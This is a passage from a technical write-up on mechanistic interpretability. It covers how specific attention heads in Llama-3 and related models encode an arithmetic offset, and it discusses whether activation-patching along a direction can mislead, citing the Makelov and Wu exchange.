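| The offset (instruction) | Needs only k | None | Each resembles other outputs with the same k |
| A push towards larger digits (correlate) | Needs at most k, along one direction | None | Differ at most in strength |
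| "Not x" (correlate) | Needs only x | None | Each resembles other outputs with the same x |
| Separate codes for x and k | Needs both, along different directions | None | All differ |

An ordinary probe gives a misleading result in the case in the last row. There, the heads would have collected both numbers but later layers would do the addition, so the heads would be closest to the instruction reading.

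A head that copies the answers from the prompt's examples can improve the answer fit even if the test answer is not among them. With Llama-3, the researcher could avoid this by using example sums between 100 and 199 and test sums between 300 and 399. The examples should also be the same for every question with a given offset.

A head with a clear gain may still be passing on an answer that earlier layers computed, so the researcher should run the same two fits on the residual stream at the final "=" just before the head's layer.

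### Grouping prompts by what the head writes

*InversionView* (2024) reads activations without choosing labels in advance, by collecting the inputs that produce nearly the same activation as a given prompt and looking at what they have in common. In a model that adds three-digit numbers, one early head's activation depended on the first digit of each number and barely changed when the other digits were changed or the numbers were swapped. The paper then confirmed the proposed flow of information by patching.

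For an FI head, the researcher would take its output on a prompt with x = 6 and k = 1 and find the most similar outputs on other prompts. If those prompts have the answer 7, that would support the computation reading. If they have k = 1 but different sums, that would support the instruction reading. If they have x = 6 but different offsets, that would suggest the head writes "not x".

Later layers could still depend heavily on a small part of the output that doesn't affect which outputs look similar. The groups can also be ambiguous. In the three-digit example, a head whose output doesn't depend on the order of two digits might have added them, or might carry both without recording which came first.

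### How Hu and colleagues found the heads that carry k

Hu and colleagues searched all 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B-instruct for those that carry the task in prompts such as "5→8, 1→4, 2→". For each offset k, they averaged every head's output over prompts that demonstrate adding k. They then added a weighted sum of these averages to the model's activations on prompts without examples, and adjusted the weights, between 0 and 1, to make the model answer x + k as often as possible. A penalty kept most of the weights close to zero.

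This left 33 heads with weights above 0.2, while the others were below 0.01. The team used only 25 of the 30 offsets to find the weights. On the other five, the weighted heads gave 87% accuracy, compared with 92% when the model saw real examples, so the weights were not just fitted to particular offsets.

The top 33 heads in Todd and colleagues' ranking, which scores heads one at a time, reached 31% accuracy, compared with 85% for the new set. A head's individual effect was therefore a poor guide to whether it belonged in the group, and the FI heads' path-patching scores may be misleading in the same way.

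To find out which of the 33 heads carried k, the team replaced the output of some of them with an average over all offsets:

| Heads that kept their information about k | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 33 | 85% |
| Only those in layers 13 and 15 | 83% |
| All except those in layers 13 and 15 | 5% |
| H15.2, H15.1 and H13.6 | 79% |
| H15.2 and H15.1 | 61% |
| H15.2 | 21% |
| H15.2, with its output multiplied by 6 | 85% |

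The last two rows show that H15.2 carries nearly all the information about k that the model needs, but too weakly to work alone. With suitable scaling, H15.1 reached 83% and H13.6 reached 66%, while no other head in these two layers got above 19%. If adding a single FI head's output to a prompt has little effect, its signal may also be too weak, and scaling it up would be an easy way to check.

### What the six directions encode

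Each head's output has 128 dimensions before the head writes it to the residual stream. For each of the three heads, the team took the 30 averages, one per offset, and found the directions along which they varied most. When the team kept only the six main directions in each head, accuracy fell slightly, from 79% to 76%.

The positions along these directions rise and fall as k increases. The team combined the six directions into six new ones that follow waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The four with periods up to 10 repeat whenever k rises by 10, so they can encode the last digit of k. The other two change slowly and give its rough size.

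The team tested this by removing parts of the output. When the team kept only the four last-digit directions of H15.2, the model usually got the last digit of the answer right, even when the whole answer was wrong. When the team removed those four directions, the model got the last digit wrong, and these mistakes accounted for nearly all of its wrong answers. The results for H13.6 were somewhat weaker.

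The direction with a period of 2 did not pass such a test. It should encode whether k is odd or even, but removing it caused few additional errors. It is also less clear that the two slow waves are really periodic. The offsets run only from 1 to 30, so a wave with a period of 50 never completes a cycle in the data, and a gentle curve that tracks the size of k might fit about as well.

The heads collect this information mostly from the answers in the examples, the same positions that the FI heads attend to. For H15.2 and H15.1, the contributions of different examples were mostly negatively correlated. The team interprets this as self-correction, in which later examples suppress errors from earlier ones. The correlation complicates the account in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, where the examples' signals roughly sum.

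The added vectors were the same for every question, so they acted as an instruction. But they were made by averaging, which would have hidden any information about x in a head's output on a single prompt. The crossed design could show whether that information is present. These three heads would also be a good test of the design, because it should detect k in their output and little else.

### How far this carries over to off-by-one addition

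In Llama-3, the three heads are roughly ten layers below the FI heads. Off-by-one addition probably needs later heads because the model has to compute each example's true sum before it can find the offset, whereas in "5→8" both numbers are in the prompt. The FI heads could therefore do the same job as Hu and colleagues' heads, but in later layers. This is plausible, but neither team has tested it.

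Results from other models give mixed support for this comparison. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the best three heads are in layer 21 of 28, at about the same relative depth as the FI heads in Llama-3, so heads that carry k can occur well past the middle of a network. But these three heads reached only 29% accuracy, compared with 91% from real examples, and two of them showed no clear waves. In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, three heads in layer 14 reached 70%, better than the 64% the model achieved with examples.

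Hu and colleagues suspect that Qwen differs because it splits numbers into digits. Gemma-2 does this too, so its FI heads may not contain the neat waves found in the Llama models. But Gemma-2's accuracy recovers at offsets of exactly ±10, which hints at something similar, because a code for the last digit of k would be the same at 10 as at 0.

Llama-3 is the best place to look for a shared code. A researcher could record its FI heads' output for offsets from 1 to 30, average it over many questions, and check whether the averages follow the same waves. If they do, the FI heads carry k in a similar form. They might still carry x as well, so the crossed design would still be needed.

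### When patching a direction misleads

After a probe finds a direction that seems to encode the answer, a researcher can test it by changing the head's output along only that direction to match another prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that, even if the model's answer changes accordingly, it can be wrong to conclude that the direction encodes the answer and that the model uses it.

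Let v be the direction, with length 1, and let p and p′ be how far the original and the donor output extend along it. The patched output is

h + (p′ − p)·v

Their toy network takes a number x, stores it in three units as (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second is dormant because it is always zero, but changing it would change the output. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit.

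We can now patch from an input of 7 into an input of 6, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The first unit differs between the inputs, and the patch puts half of that difference into the second unit. The stored values become (6.5, 0.5, 6), so the output is 2 × 0.5 + 6 = 7. The patch has changed the output from 6 to 7 by changing only two units that contribute nothing to the normal computation.

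Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small's name task. They searched for directions that would reverse which name the model preferred, once inside the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

| What they patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream |
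|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the whole activation slightly favored the correct name. MLPs are prone to this because they have many more internal units than outputs. Here, 3,072 units feed into 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the directions inside the layer have no effect on its output. The team even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

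### The reply and a problem with the toy network

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as a real part of how a network can work. They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2, because the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often perform a task together, so a component whose patch removes nearly half the lead is important even if patching it alone rarely changes the answer.

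The reply's main technical argument is that the test for illusions can reject a correct explanation. In the toy network, only the third unit carries the input to the output. But when the disconnected part of that unit's direction is removed, patching along the rest from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction looks illusory by this test.

That result depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1 after they remove the disconnected part, which weakens the patch. Calculating from the network's weights shows that rescaling the vector to length 1 makes the patched output exactly 5, so the correct direction passes. This contradicts their claim that rescaling would make the problem worse.

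But the misleading direction also passes. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction in its hidden layer can affect that output directly, and both candidates reduce to that direction once their disconnected parts are removed. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. GPT-2 provides better evidence, because the same test gave very different results for the MLP and the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the distinction in the toy network is artificial, because rotating its hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

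### Checks for the FI heads

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used stronger controls in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples demonstrated a factual relation, and corrupted versions of those prompts. Patching 68 to 73 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions from the intact prompts recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while patching all the other dimensions recovered none. Patching random sets of the same size had little effect, and swapping in the values for a different relation moved the answers towards that relation.

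Patching the remaining dimensions as a control would have missed the problem in the toy network. There, patching everything changes the output from 6 to 7, and so does patching the misleading direction alone. Because the network is linear, patching everything else must leave the output unchanged (this calculation comes from neither paper). The control shows that the chosen dimensions account for the effect, but not that the model normally uses them.

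For the FI heads, the most useful check is to swap the whole output before testing a single "answer" direction. If the direction has a much larger effect than the whole output, as in the GPT-2 MLP, it probably activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Directions that come from natural variation in the output, like the six in Hu and colleagues' study, are also safer than directions that a search selected for their effect. A dormant direction hardly varies between prompts, so it would barely show up in that natural variation.

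Researchers can also remove the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, but this is harder for attention heads than for MLPs. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 that every later component ignores, so they kept only the part that the heads that copy the name could read. For H39.7, the natural equivalent is to keep only the part of its output that distinguishes the ten digits through the unembedding. This part has at most nine dimensions. If patching it still shifts the prediction towards x + k with later layers held fixed, the direction encodes the answer in a form the unembedding can use. If the effect disappears, the direction may be misleading, or one of the three remaining MLP layers may normally use the removed part.
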